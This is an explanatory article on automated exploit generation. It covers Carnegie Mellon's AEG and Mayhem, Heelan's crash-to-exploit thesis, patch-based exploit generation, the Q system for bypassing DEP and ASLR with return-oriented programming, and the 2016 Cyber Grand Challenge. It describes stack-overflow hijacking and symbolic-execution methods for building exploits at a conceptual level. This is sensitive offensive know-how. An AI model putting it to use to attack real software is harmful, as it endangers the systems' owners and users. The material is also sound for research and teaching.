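# Automated exploit generation from Carnegie Mellon's AEG to AI-driven hacking

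## What is automatic exploit generation, and how can a computer do it?

Automatic exploit generation means finding an exploitable bug in a program and producing a working exploit for it without human help. An exploit is an input (a file, a network message, a line typed at a prompt) that uses a bug to make the program do what an attacker wants. People have traditionally written exploits by hand, which is slow and requires detailed knowledge of file formats, operating systems and processors. In *AEG* (2011), Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues described a system of the same name, built at Carnegie Mellon University, that did both steps automatically on real programs. It used no machine learning, and its methods came from program verification, which uses logic to prove what software can and cannot do.

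### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is any mistake in a program. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use, and most bugs are not vulnerabilities. The Carnegie Mellon group gave an example in a later article, *Automatic Exploit Generation*. In June 2012 the group fuzzed the 1,168 programs in one directory of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of mutated inputs to see which make it fail. The group used a crude fuzzer that tried every single-letter option, each followed by a very long file name. In thirteen minutes it produced 756 crashes, which were caused by 52 distinct bugs in 29 programs. Five of those bugs would have let an attacker take control of a program.

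Picking out those five is the hard part, because often the only way to be sure that a bug is exploitable is to build the exploit, as Heelan (2009) pointed out in *Game Over! Thank you for playing Academia* when announcing a master's thesis on automating the process. The thesis's introduction, which a blog reposted as *MSc Computer Science Dissertation* (2010), explains that developers who dismiss a dangerous bug leave their customers exposed, while those who treat a harmless one as dangerous delay everything else to investigate it. Ubuntu, another version of Linux, had more than 103,000 open bugs in its database in January 2013, so a machine that writes exploits would obviously help developers decide what to fix first, and it would obviously help attackers too.

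### The return address

AEG and Heelan's program were both built to produce control-flow hijacks, attacks that let the attacker control which instruction the target program runs next. The classic method is to overflow a buffer on the stack.

A program consists largely of functions that call one another. When one function calls another, the processor saves the address of the instruction it must return to, called the return address, in a region of memory called the stack. The called function then reserves space just below the return address for its own variables, including any buffers, which are fixed-size areas for holding data such as text. When the function finishes, the processor reads the stored return address and continues from there. In the basic design, nothing checks whether that address has changed since it was saved.

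Text fills a buffer from low addresses to high ones. If the program copies in more than the buffer can hold, the excess overwrites the neighbouring variables and then the return address. The Carnegie Mellon group's example was a small Debian utility with a 108-byte buffer, 28 bytes of other data above it, and the 4-byte return address above that. The programmer had not limited the length of the copied text, so the last four bytes of a 140-byte text replaced the return address and controlled where the program went next. In the classic attack, the new address points back into the buffer, where the attacker has placed machine code disguised as text. That code usually opens a command shell, from which the attacker can run anything the program had permission to run.

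Operating systems have two standard defences. DEP stops the processor from running data as code, so machine code entered as text does not run. ASLR randomises where things are in memory, so the attacker has to guess which address to write, and a wrong guess will probably just crash the program. Attackers have found ways round both, but Avgerinos and colleagues did not try to make AEG's exploits work against either.

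Even without defences, a programmer's mistake may not be exploitable. Avgerinos and colleagues use the example of a program that copies a 12-byte buffer into a 10-byte one. A tool that inspects source code would report this as an error. But compilers, which translate source code into instructions for the processor, pad buffers to align data in memory. Here both buffers would get 16 bytes, so the two extra bytes would land in unused padding. The source code doesn't show this padding. To tell an exploitable overflow from a harmless one, a tool has to examine the compiled program and how it lays out memory when it runs.

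### Running a program on unknowns

Fuzzing finds bugs by luck, and some bugs need a great deal of it. Take an invented program that reads three numbers:

    read a, b, v
    t = 3*a + b
    if a > 20: stop
    if t == 71: write v just past the end of the buffer
    stop

Suppose the slot just past the end of the buffer holds the return address. If the numbers are 32 bits long, only one value of b in about 4.3 billion triggers the faulty write for any given a. A fuzzer that picks numbers at random could run for a very long time without triggering the write.

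Symbolic execution gets there directly, by running the program on unknowns instead of fixed inputs and recording the conditions that lead down each path. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, trace the method to software testing in the mid-1970s. The engine keeps two records. One lists what each variable equals in terms of the unknowns; after the second line of the program above, its entry for t is 3a + b. The other is the path predicate, the logical formula an input must satisfy to follow the path so far. It begins as simply "true". At each branch the engine splits in two, adding the branch condition to one copy of the formula and its opposite to the other. The invented program has three paths:

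- a > 20 (the program stops at the first test)
- a ≤ 20 ∧ 3a + b ≠ 71 (it runs harmlessly to the end)
- a ≤ 20 ∧ 3a + b = 71 (it makes the faulty write)

The sign ∧ means "and". The engine passes each formula to a constraint solver, software that finds values satisfying a logical formula or shows that none exist. For the path with the faulty write, a solver might return a = 20, b = 11 and v = 0, since 60 + 11 = 71 and the formula puts no condition on v. Running the program on these values triggers the bug. If a formula has no solution, no input can follow its path, so the engine drops that path. Adding a test for a > 30 at the end of the program would create such a path, because a cannot be both at most 20 and more than 30.

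Symbolic execution works at industrial scale. Baldoni and colleagues report that Microsoft has run symbolic execution tools around the clock since 2008, and that they found nearly a third of the bugs discovered during the development of Windows 7. A well-known weakness is that every branch can double the number of paths, and a loop can make the number infinite. The solver is the other bottleneck, because the formulas are very hard to solve in the worst case. Most are easy in practice. In one experiment with 5.6 million queries, the Carnegie Mellon group found that 99.98% of those the solver could solve took a second or less. Formulas with complicated arithmetic, such as the scrambling in hash functions, can be too hard for it.

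### An exploit as the solution to a formula

The input a = 20, b = 11, v = 0 crashes the invented program, because the processor tries to continue from address 0. It is not yet a hijack. For that the attacker needs a particular value of v, and the 2011 paper's definition supplies the missing condition. An exploit, for Avgerinos and colleagues, is an input ε that satisfies

Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true

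Π_bug is the path predicate of a run that breaks a safety rule, such as never writing outside a buffer. Any input that satisfies this predicate triggers the bug. Π_exploit describes what the attacker wants to happen next. It may only require that the processor jump to an invalid address if the goal is a crash, but a shell requires that the attacker's code be intact in memory and that the processor run it next, from the beginning.

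Suppose the code the attacker wants to run is already in memory at address 5000. Then Π_bug is a ≤ 20 ∧ 3a + b = 71, Π_exploit is v = 5000, and the solver returns a = 20, b = 11, v = 5000. Suppose the program also rejects any v above 1000 before it reaches the faulty write. This adds v ≤ 1000 to Π_bug, so the combined formula has no solution. The bug still crashes the program, but nobody can use this path to reach that code. Real programs filter and transform their inputs in many such ways, and working out by hand which values get through, and in what form, is a large part of why exploit writing is slow.

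Automatic exploit generation reverses the goal of program verification. A verifier normally takes a program and a safety rule and tries to prove that no input can break the rule, which means accounting for every path. Avgerinos and colleagues used the same techniques to prove that a program is exploitable. This requires only one path, and the proof is an input that anyone can run. Advances in verification tools therefore tend to improve tools for attacking software as well.

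When the solver finds no answer, the result covers only that path and that kind of attack, so a failed search is weak evidence that the program is secure. A successful search can also be wrong if the formulas model the processor incorrectly. According to *Automatic Exploit Generation*, the group needed almost a year to stop finding errors in its description of the instructions that shift bits left and right. AEG therefore ran each exploit against the real program before reporting success. The definition also leaves out some attacks, such as recovering a secret key by timing a calculation, because they break no safety rule of this kind.

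### Starting from a patch, or from a crash

Avgerinos and colleagues credit the idea of describing an exploit by a formula to *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, a 2008 paper by David Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues. Brumley led that team and also worked on AEG. Their method starts from a software update. Vendors often fix a vulnerability by adding a check that rejects dangerous inputs, and anyone who compares the old program with the new one can find the check. An input that fails the check is probably an exploit for the old version.

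Their running example is a program that takes a 32-bit number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and sets aside that much memory. Numbers of this size wrap round to zero after 2³² − 1, so a huge input can produce a tiny result, and the program then has far less memory than it expects. The patch adds a check that the result is larger than the input. For even inputs, the formula for failing the check is

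input mod 2 = 0 ∧ s = input + 2 (mod 2³²) ∧ ¬(s > input)

where ¬ means "not". Only 2³² − 2 satisfies it. On the odd side 2³² − 3 and 2³² − 1 fail the check too, so exactly three inputs out of some 4.3 billion are dangerous, and the patch gives away all three.

Brumley and colleagues tried the method on five Microsoft programs and got an exploit for each, usually within minutes and in the fastest case in under 30 seconds. This worried them because it took about a day for 80% of machines to check Windows Update for a new patch, so an attacker who received the patch early had plenty of time to attack machines that didn't have it yet.

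How much they had automated was disputed. They counted any input that broke the safety rule as an exploit. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected within weeks of publication that this is not what people mean by a working exploit, and that the method automated only one of the many steps, and only in certain cases. The results partly support this objection. One of the five exploits read files that should have been off limits, one froze the machine, and the other three at first only crashed their targets. The team did turn those three into control-flow hijacks, but by repeating the attack until memory happened to be laid out as the exploit expected. They left building the attacker's goal into the formula for future work, so in the terms of 2011, they had Π_bug without Π_exploit. They also needed a patch, so somebody else had to have found the bug already.

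Sean Heelan's 2009 Oxford thesis took the step from breaking a safety rule to running the attacker's code. His software started from an input already known to crash the program, which a fuzzer can produce in large numbers. It ran the program on that input, tracking how each byte moved through memory and what conditions the program placed on it. It then combined the resulting formula with a condition that the attacker's code must run, and gave both to a solver. Older tools had searched memory for recognisable pieces of the input and filled in a template, so they failed whenever the program altered its input in an unanticipated way. Heelan's software handled stack overflows of the kind described above, as well as overflows that corrupt other stored code addresses or the destination of a later write. One of its test cases was a vulnerability in a large, real server program. Avgerinos and colleagues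 later called the techniques "roughly analogous" to those of 2008, which seems ungenerous given the step Heelan had added.

The thesis's method needed a person to supply both the crashing input and the code to run, and it accounted for ASLR but no other defence. Heelan also saw early that some exploits need information that the crash does not contain. To exploit an overflow on the heap, the memory a program requests as it runs, an attacker often has to arrange that memory beforehand, and the path to the crash doesn't show how. Years later, in *PhD Thesis*, Heelan called it a conceptual flaw to expect a crashing input to become an exploit in a single step. Human exploit writers mostly discard the crashing input once they understand the bug, then write what amounts to a new program with the bug as one component. Heelan applied this criticism to the 2009 thesis and to every other system then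 known. AEG also made the conversion in one step, but it could find the bug itself, without a patch or crash to start from.

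## How did AEG and Mayhem work, and what did they exploit?

AEG needed the target's source code to find bugs by itself. It searched the source for the bug because named variables and buffers make source code much faster to search than a compiled program, which has only registers and one long stretch of memory. It then examined the compiled program to work out the exploit, because that memory contains the return address.

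### From source code to a shell

Avgerinos and colleagues demonstrate AEG on iwconfig, a Linux utility of about 3,400 lines that configures wireless cards. The copy they attacked ran with administrator privileges no matter who started it, so anyone who hijacked it gained those privileges. The bug, public since 2003, was in a function that copied a name typed by the user into a 32-byte buffer without checking the name's length.

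AEG has six stages. In the first, a person compiles the program with two compilers. One produces the version to attack, and the other produces bytecode, an intermediate form that keeps the source code's variables and buffers. In the second stage, AEG finds the program's largest fixed-size buffer and makes the unknown input at least 10% longer than that buffer, so that the input can overflow a buffer.

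The third stage runs the bytecode symbolically to look for a bug. In iwconfig, AEG follows a short chain of function calls to the faulty copy and finds that the name can run past the end of the buffer. This gives it the path predicate Π_bug and the names of the buffer and the function, but no addresses. To find the addresses, the fourth stage uses the solver to generate an input that triggers the bug (here, a name longer than 32 bytes) and runs the compiled program on it under a debugger. AEG stops the program at the faulty function and records from the stack where the buffer starts, where the return address is, and what lies between them.

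The fifth stage uses these addresses to build Π_exploit. AEG takes the attacker's code from a collection of about 20 pieces and tries every place in memory where the input could put it. Some pieces contain only letters and digits, for programs that reject other characters. In the last stage, the solver looks for an input that satisfies both formulas, and AEG runs the program on that input to see whether a shell opens. If the solver finds no such input, AEG tries another piece of code. If none of the pieces work, it goes back to searching for bugs.

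AEG produced the iwconfig exploit in half a second once the input length had been worked out. Avgerinos and colleagues reported in their conference talk that students in a software security class, who had written exploits before, took an average of four hours to write the same one.

The program must also not crash before it reads the return address. In a download tool called htget, the faulty function uses one of its arguments after the overflow. The arguments are just above the return address, so an overflow that went past that address would replace the argument with junk. AEG's formula for htget therefore stops at the return address. When the attacker's code doesn't fit below that point, AEG overwrites the arguments with the same values it saw there in the fourth stage. This works only if the values are the same on the next run. Heelan (2010) pointed out in *Misleading the Public for Fun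 and Profit* that they often aren't, because many are heap addresses, which can change every time the program starts.

Stack addresses also shift with the length of the command and the user's settings, even with ASLR off, and AEG corrects for this. Its exploits still work only on one compiled version of a program on one kind of system, so AEG would have to start again if the program were built with a different compiler.

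### Cutting down the number of paths

AEG can exploit a bug only if its symbolic execution engine reaches it. Avgerinos and colleagues built AEG on an existing engine, KLEE, which by itself found only one of the bugs that AEG exploited, the one in iwconfig. Much of the trouble comes from loops that copy text. C programs mark the end of a text with a zero byte, so such a loop tests whether each byte is zero, and the engine splits at every test. A 42-byte input produces 42 copies of the engine, one for each length the text could have, and many of those lengths are too short to overflow anything.

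The team's remedy was preconditioned symbolic execution, which rules out unpromising inputs before the run begins. The path predicate starts as a precondition, Π_prec, rather than as "true", and the engine drops any branch that contradicts it. If the precondition is that the text fills the whole input, each test in the copying loop has only one possible result, so a single copy of the engine gets through the loop.

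The 2011 paper works out the savings for a program with N branches that each test one byte of input, then a copying loop of up to S steps, then M more branches. The number that matters is how many copies of the engine, which the paper calls interpreters, it takes to cover every path. Here are the counts for N = 3, M = 2 and S = 10:

| Precondition | Formula | Interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2^N · S · 2^M | 320 |
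| Known length | 2^N · 2^M | 32 |
| Known prefix of P bytes | 2^(N−P) · (S−P) · 2^M | 64 if P = 2 |
| Complete sample input | 1 | 1 |

Fixing the length excludes very few inputs, since each byte can still take 255 values instead of 256. But it removes the factor S, and S is usually much larger than 10, because many buffers hold hundreds of bytes. A prefix is useful when a program checks the start of its input before doing anything else. An image viewer, for instance, may reject any file without the right header, and with the header fixed the engine doesn't waste time on rejected files. The risk is that some exploits depend on a malformed header. A precondition loses no exploits if every exploit satisfies it:

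Π_bug ∧ Π_exploit ⇒ Π_prec

where ⇒ means "implies". AEG's preconditions didn't always meet this standard, and the team accepted missing some exploits in return for speed. A complete sample input is the extreme case. It leaves one path, and AEG only has to decide whether that path is exploitable, which is useful to someone who already has a crash.

With a limit of 10,000 seconds per program, fixing the input length almost tripled the number of exploitable bugs AEG found. Successful searches took about as long either way.

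Many paths still remain, and AEG has two rules of thumb for choosing which to explore first. Under the first, buggy-path-first, AEG moves a path up the queue when it finds a bug there and keeps exploring it, whereas KLEE reports the bug and abandons the path. The theory is that a programmer who has made one mistake with a buffer will probably make another nearby. This helped with tipxd, a program that reserves one byte too few for a file name. That mistake is not exploitable, but further along the same path the program passes the name to a logging function in a way that is exploitable. The second rule, loop exhaustion, gives priority to the interpreter that goes round a loop as many times as it can and puts the others at the back of the queue. Many engines stop after a few rounds, perhaps three, which is sensible for testing as much code as possible but will never overflow a 512-byte buffer.

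### What AEG exploited

Avgerinos and colleagues tested AEG on 14 open-source programs chosen from public vulnerability lists. It produced 16 working exploits, taking an average of 114.6 seconds each. The median was about 17 seconds, but one mail program took more than 21 minutes, which raised the average considerably. Two of the exploits were zero-days, one in htget and one in expect, a scripting tool.

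Ten of the 16 exploits needed no extra information from the user. AEG used no precondition for four and inferred the input length for the other six. Five more needed a prefix or something like it. For the mail program, for example, the user had to specify that the input contained an @ sign. The last, in a small web server, needed a complete sample request because without one, the engine got stuck on all the places where spaces and line breaks could go.

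The range of attacks was narrow. Of the 16 exploits, 14 were stack overflows and two were format string attacks. Format string attacks work on programs that use the attacker's text as the template for their output, because certain codes in a template make the printing function write to memory. Only two of the 16 exploits worked over a network, and the rest required the attacker to already be able to run programs on the target machine. Both zero-days were of this local kind, and Avgerinos and colleagues conceded that such attacks are mostly "not terribly exciting". The targets were also mostly small and old, and the advisories that carry a year date from 2001 to 2007.

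In the paper's introduction, Avgerinos and colleagues nevertheless claimed that AEG disproved the belief that untrained attackers would find it hard to discover new vulnerabilities and write zero-day exploits. Professional exploit writers read the paper in December 2010, two months before the conference, and were scathing. On the security mailing list Dailydave, a post signed dave compared the work to inventing a gun that can only shoot dodos. Miller (2010), in *Re: Automatic Exploitation Paper Peer Review*, listed the restrictions that made the problem easy. AEG needed source code, and it couldn't handle heap overflows, ASLR, DEP or stack canaries (check values next to the return address that reveal an overflow before the function returns).

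Heelan disputed the claim about untrained attackers. In the most basic course at the security company Immunity, he had seen people who had never used a debugger write exploits of this quality within a couple of days, and he thought that getting AEG to run would take about as much training. If that is right, AEG gave attackers very little uplift (ability beyond what they would have had without it) and saved them time only on bugs that were already easy to exploit.

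The team responded, in a statement Aitel (2010) quoted in the same thread, that there appeared to be "no legitimate complaint about the research itself". That was too dismissive, because Heelan's point about addresses that change between runs and the critics' point about the heap were both technical. Avgerinos and colleagues had called heap overflows a straightforward extension of their method, which Heelan and dave both took as proof that they didn't know how people write heap exploits. The Carnegie Mellon group later came close to agreeing when *Automatic Exploit Generation* described heap overflows on modern operating systems as a difficult challenge, partly because newer systems build defences into the heap itself.

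### Doing without source code

The need for source code was the first of Miller's restrictions to be removed. The group had already worked around it once, at a 2010 hacking competition where one task was to exploit a compiled program. They ran the program through a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code, fixed some of the decompiler's mistakes and gave the result to AEG. AEG produced an exploit in under a minute.

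*Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) presented a system that worked directly on compiled programs. Mayhem could therefore analyze commercial software, for which outsiders rarely have the source, but it had to execute far more instructions. For iwconfig, AEG executed about 11,000 bytecode instructions and Mayhem about 395,000 machine instructions, of which only 2,200 handled the attacker's input. Mayhem tracks the input as it moves through memory and sends only the blocks of instructions that touch it to the symbolic engine, while the processor runs the rest at full speed. Cha and colleagues found that this made Mayhem about eight times as fast on average.

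Compiled code also has no labelled buffers to check for overflows, so Mayhem instead checks whether the address of the next instruction depends on the input, or whether part of the input appears in an output template. In either case, it builds an exploit formula much as AEG did and passes it to the solver.

Memory was a bigger problem. Some symbolic execution engines follow one path at a time, which takes little memory but means restarting the program for every path, and a web server may execute millions of instructions before it accepts its first connection. Engines such as KLEE and AEG keep all their unfinished paths in memory, which is much faster until the memory is full. Mayhem uses hybrid symbolic execution, which keeps paths in memory up to a limit and then saves further ones to disk as checkpoints. A checkpoint contains the path predicate but not the contents of the program's memory,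 so it takes only about 30 kilobytes. To resume a path, Mayhem gets an input from the solver that satisfies the predicate and runs the program on it at full speed to the point where the path left off, without repeating any of the symbolic work.

Cha and colleagues measured how much time restarting adds on echo, a small utility that prints its input. With six unknown bytes, covering every path took 1,400 seconds when they ran one path at a time and about 25 seconds when they kept all the paths in memory. On a Windows program called MiniShare, the hybrid method was ten times as fast as running one path at a time.

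### Addresses that depend on the input

Mayhem's other new technique, index-based memory modelling, handles programs that use their input to decide where in memory to read. Compiled code often does this. To convert text to lower case, for example, a program may use each character as a position in a table and read the replacement from there. If the character is unknown, so is the cell the program reads. Many engines pick a character and continue, but that fixes a byte of the input, and the exploit may need a different value. The alternative is to let the read refer to any cell in memory, but a 32-bit machine has about 4.3 billion of them, and the formulas become very slow to solve.

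As a compromise, Mayhem picks one address for a write to an unknown address but considers a range of addresses for a read. It finds the lowest and highest positions the program could read by repeatedly halving the range and checking with the solver, then puts only the cells in that range into the formula. It also simplifies their contents where it can. For example, the 256 entries of the lower-case table reduce to three parts: the capital letters, whose codes increase by 32, and the codes below and above them, which stay the same. If the range has 1,024 cells or more, Mayhem picks a single address instead, preferably one whose contents the attacker controls.

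The first version of Mayhem always picked a single address, which Cha and colleagues found "severely limiting". Mayhem eventually exploited 29 programs, but without the new model it could not exploit 12 of them, including all seven Windows programs, even after several hours.

### What Mayhem exploited

The other 22 programs ran on Linux, and two of the 29 exploits were zero-days. The fastest exploit, for iwconfig, took two seconds to generate, and the slowest, for a Windows program called Dizzy, took almost four hours. On a sample of programs from the AEG test, Mayhem was 3.4 times slower than AEG on average, which seems a small drawback given that it doesn't need the source code.

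But Mayhem often had a lot of help. In 10 of the 29 cases, Cha and colleagues gave it an input that already crashed the program. Somebody else had found those bugs, and Mayhem turned the crashes into exploits, roughly as Heelan's 2009 software had done. Six of the seven Windows programs were in this group, so the results provide little evidence about whether Mayhem could find bugs in Windows software. For five other programs the team supplied an input prefix, and for the remaining 14 only an input length.

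Mayhem needed those crashing inputs. In a further experiment, Cha and colleagues gave Mayhem less and less of the crashing input for six of the programs. Most of the programs had a threshold at which removing one more character could stop Mayhem from finding the bug in the time allowed.

The exploits were also of the same two kinds as before, 25 stack overflows and four format string attacks, and nearly all of the vulnerabilities were already public. Mayhem had models of only about 30 Linux system calls and 12 Windows library functions, and it couldn't analyse programs whose threads interact. According to *Automatic Exploit Generation*, it typically couldn't handle bugs deep inside large programs such as Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader, or bugs that an attacker can reach only after a long exchange of messages, such as logging in.

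### Q and the standard defences

Mayhem, like AEG, did not try to defeat ASLR or DEP, and Cha and colleagues acknowledged that these defences would probably stop its exploits. They answered the objection that this made the work academic by pointing to Q, the group's separate system for defeating these defences.

*Q* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2011) relied on a known weakness in each defence. DEP has to let the program's own code run, so in return-oriented programming the attacker supplies a list of addresses instead of new code. Each address leads to a few instructions in the existing program that end with a return, which sends the processor to the next address on the list. ASLR is meant to prevent this by hiding the addresses. At the time, though, Linux randomised the position of shared libraries but not of the main program, unless its developer had chosen otherwise, and many popular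 Windows applications hadn't turned ASLR on.

Q searches the code that stays at fixed addresses for usable fragments and proves what each one does, using the same kind of logic as program verifiers. Small programs lack many of the most convenient fragments, so Q looks for combinations of others with the same effect. It then takes an exploit that the defences would block, records its path through the program, and solves for an input that follows the same path but contains the addresses of the chosen fragments. Schwartz and colleagues adapted nine public exploits this way, five for Windows programs and four for Linux ones.

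Cha and colleagues cited this work as showing that Q could convert a blocked exploit into a working one "with high probability", but they did not test Q on Mayhem's exploits. The evidence for "high probability" is weaker than it appears. Q could build a list of addresses from 80% of the Linux programs larger than 20 kilobytes, but an attacker still has to get that list into memory and make the program use it. Q also failed on some of the exploits it was given, and Schwartz and colleagues do not report how many.

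Q also couldn't reliably attack programs that let the system randomise all of their code. Such programs were rare in 2011, making up only 66 of the 1,298 on one team member's Ubuntu machine. Operating system developers had avoided full randomisation because it slows programs down and can break some of them, and Schwartz and colleagues urged them to reconsider.

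## What did the Cyber Grand Challenge show?

In 2012 the Carnegie Mellon group tested Mayhem on programs it had chosen, nearly all with bugs that were already public. The group did not choose the programs in two later tests. The first covered everything in Debian. The second was the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran in 2016. In this contest, machines attacked and defended programs they had never seen.

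### Every program in Debian

The best-known figures for the Debian study come from Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*. Mayhem examined 37,391 programs and found 13,875 new bugs and 250 exploits that opened a shell, at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit. Some of the figures are inconsistent. Brumley puts the computing time at three CPU-years, or five minutes per program, but three years divided among 37,391 programs is about 42 minutes each. At 28 cents per bug, the total cost would be about $3,900, which is about $16 per exploit rather than $21.

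The prices seem to come from an earlier experiment, which *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) describes in more detail. The group found 11,687 bugs in 33,248 programs and confirmed exploits for 152 of them. At 28 cents per bug, that does come to about $21 per exploit. *Automatic Exploit Generation* gives similar totals, with more than 13,000 bugs, more than 150 of them exploitable. The group used its own cluster, so the 28 cents was an estimate of what the work would have cost on computers rented from Amazon. The computing time is uncertain here too. The 2014 paper's text gives 18 CPU-months, which fits its limit of 15 minutes per run, but its results table lists a run time of nearly 90 months. If the higher figure is right, an exploit could have cost about five times as much.

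Most of these bugs were not useful to an attacker, although $100 would be cheap for an exploit that was. When the group reported its first 1,200 crashes to Debian, Rebert (2013), in *1.2k bug reports for Debian, some may be security*, confirmed that most had no security implications. Mayhem had varied the commands, settings and files it gave each program but not network messages. A crash therefore mattered only if the program ran with more privileges than the person who started it, or if it opened files from untrusted sources. Otherwise, a user who exploited the program would get a shell with only the privileges they already had. Fixing the bugs was also much slower than finding them. Debian had fixed 162 by the time of the 2014 paper, and Avgerinos and colleagues wrote that they spent most of their time on practical problems such as identifying the right developer.

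The run used an extended version of Mayhem called MergePoint, which had a new way of limiting the number of paths. Take a loop that looks at 100 characters and counts the letter B. It has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, because each character either is a B or isn't. If a bug appears only when the count is exactly 75, an engine that follows one path at a time will probably never reach it. MergePoint's technique, veritesting, covers both sides of the branch with one expression:

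new count = ite(character = B, count + 1, count)

where ite(c, x, y) means x if c is true and y otherwise. After the loop, a single formula describes every path, and the solver looks for an input that makes the count 75. MergePoint found this bug in 47 seconds, while Mayhem, KLEE and two other engines failed to find it in an hour. On 1,023 ordinary programs, veritesting raised the number of bugs found from 76 to 148. The cost is harder formulas, so the solver's share of the running time rose from 19% to 63%. MergePoint also has to go back to single paths whenever the program calls the operating system or does something else that is hard to summarise in a formula.

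### The rules of the contest

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a contest for cyber reasoning systems, machines that find, exploit and patch vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA's *CGC* reports that it began with more than 100 teams. In the qualifying round, their systems had 24 hours to analyse 131 programs, and causing a crash counted as an exploit. Seven finalists met in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, next to the hacking conference DEF CON. Each had 64 powerful servers, and an air gap separated the machines from their makers. The final lasted 96 rounds and a little over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event.

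Each system defended its own copies of the same programs and attacked the other six systems' copies. An exploit could prove a control-flow hijack by crashing the program with agreed values in the processor, including the address of the next instruction. Or it could leak four bytes from a secret page of memory, which stood in for stealing data. A system could also patch any of its programs, but this took the program out of service for a round, and rivals received the patched version and could look for remaining bugs.

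Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they designed. Each program earned a score in each round:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke some of the program's functions or made it use more time or memory. Security was 2, or 1 if any rival exploited the program. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of rivals that the system itself exploited. With full availability, some typical results were:

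| Situation in one round | Score |
|---|---|
| No rival exploits the program, and the system exploits all six rivals | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Nobody exploits anybody | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| A rival exploits the program, and the system exploits nobody | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| The program is out of service for a patch | 0 |

A system with no exploit of its own lost one point when it patched a program, and regained it in the following round if the patch stopped a continuing attack. If the attack never came, the system lost two points and regained none. A slow patch kept losing points for as long as it stayed in place. Overhead of up to 5% carried no penalty, but the availability score fell steeply beyond that, so Brumley's team concluded that above 5% it could be better to run the original, unpatched program. DARPA kept the exact penalty formula secret to stop teams from gaming it, which made this decision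 hard to automate.

### How Mayhem won

ForAllSecure, which Brumley co-founded to develop Mayhem, entered its contest version and won the $2 million first prize. DARPA (2016) awarded second place and $1 million to Xandra, and third place and $750,000 to Mechanical Phish. Engineers from the company GrammaTech and hackers from the University of Virginia built Xandra, which combined symbolic execution with methods for rewriting compiled programs. Shellphish, a hacking team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, built Mechanical Phish, writing most of it in the three months before the final.

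Mayhem won even though it broke down partway through. It was taking too long to receive data from the contest, and it did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds, according to *the only winning move* (2016), a blog's analysis of the scores DARPA released. The scores show that Mayhem built its whole lead over a machine with no software on it in the first 40 rounds. After that, it scored almost exactly what such a machine would have, which was enough to stay ahead.

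The same analysis estimated that an idle entry would have scored 258,500 points, placing third behind Mayhem (270,042) and Xandra (262,036) and ahead of Mechanical Phish (254,452). The estimate assumes that any exploit that worked on one rival would also have worked on the idle entry, and it may miss exploits that failed only because every rival had already patched. But in *Mechanical Phish*, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) made their own calculation and also placed an idle entry third.

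Doing nothing was a good strategy because the attacks were weak. The finalists exploited only 20 of the 82 sets of programs, so most patches protected programs that nobody exploited. Mechanical Phish was the best attacker, with exploits for 15 programs against 11 for the next best system, but it installed patches as soon as they were ready and lost a round of points each time. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues calculate that it would have come first, with 271,506 points, if it had patched only the programs it could exploit itself. They admit that this is hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand how many programs the machines would exploit.

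The defensive results looked better. DARPA had included re-creations of famous vulnerabilities, and *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reported that six of the seven systems patched the one exploited by SQL Slammer, a worm that hit 75,000 computers in under ten minutes in 2003. Six also produced an exploit for it. Six patched Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that exposed the memory of secure web servers, but only one produced an exploit. The systems took minutes to do work that had taken people days or weeks.

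But a patch did not prove that a system had found the bug. Mechanical Phish applied the same general defences to every program, such as encrypting return addresses, without using any knowledge of how an attacker could exploit it. The organisers had wanted patches that corrected the specific flaw, and expected the penalties for overhead to discourage general defences. But they had also padded each program with a PDF file that it didn't need and code to check that file. Price and colleagues recount that teams learned to remove this padding to offset the overhead of general defences. Some teams also hid back doors in their patches in case a rival reused them. One team added a bug that looked easy to exploit but could never run on the contest machines, and several rivals wasted attacks on it.

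### Fuzzing and symbolic execution together

The Carnegie Mellon group had built its reputation on symbolic execution, but Brumley writes that looking for the single best method was a mistake. The contest version of Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution. These shares count only the method that finally triggered the bug. Often symbolic execution had first produced an input that reached a promising part of the program, and the fuzzer then worked from that input.

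Fuzzing and symbolic execution get stuck in different places. A precise condition, such as 3a + b = 71 in the earlier example, can stop a fuzzer but not a solver. If a large, complicated stretch of code followed that condition, the symbolic engine would have too many paths to explore, but the fuzzer could start from the solver's answer and try huge numbers of variations on it.

Mechanical Phish similarly alternated between fuzzing and symbolic execution. Its fuzzer, AFL, kept any input that reached new code and mutated it further. Another component, Driller, ran the program symbolically along each input AFL had kept, looking for code AFL hadn't reached and solving for inputs that would reach it. Because Driller stayed close to paths AFL had found, it had far fewer paths to explore. To turn a crash into an exploit, Mechanical Phish still used much the same method as Heelan's 2009 software.

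### Against people at DEF CON

The organisers of DEF CON's annual hacking contest had copied the format of the Cyber Grand Challenge so that the winning machine, Mayhem, could play against people. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge for DARPA, said beforehand that any finish but last place "would be shocking". Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The 14th-placed team had 73,368 and the winner, Carnegie Mellon's Plaid Parliament of Pwning, had 113,555.

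Brumley, who was also the winning team's faculty mentor, calls the machine competitive and notes that it was ahead of some teams for two of the three days. The narrow gap to 14th place is weaker evidence of this than it seems. If the scoring was as similar to the machine contest's as the format was, every team earned many points just for keeping its programs running.

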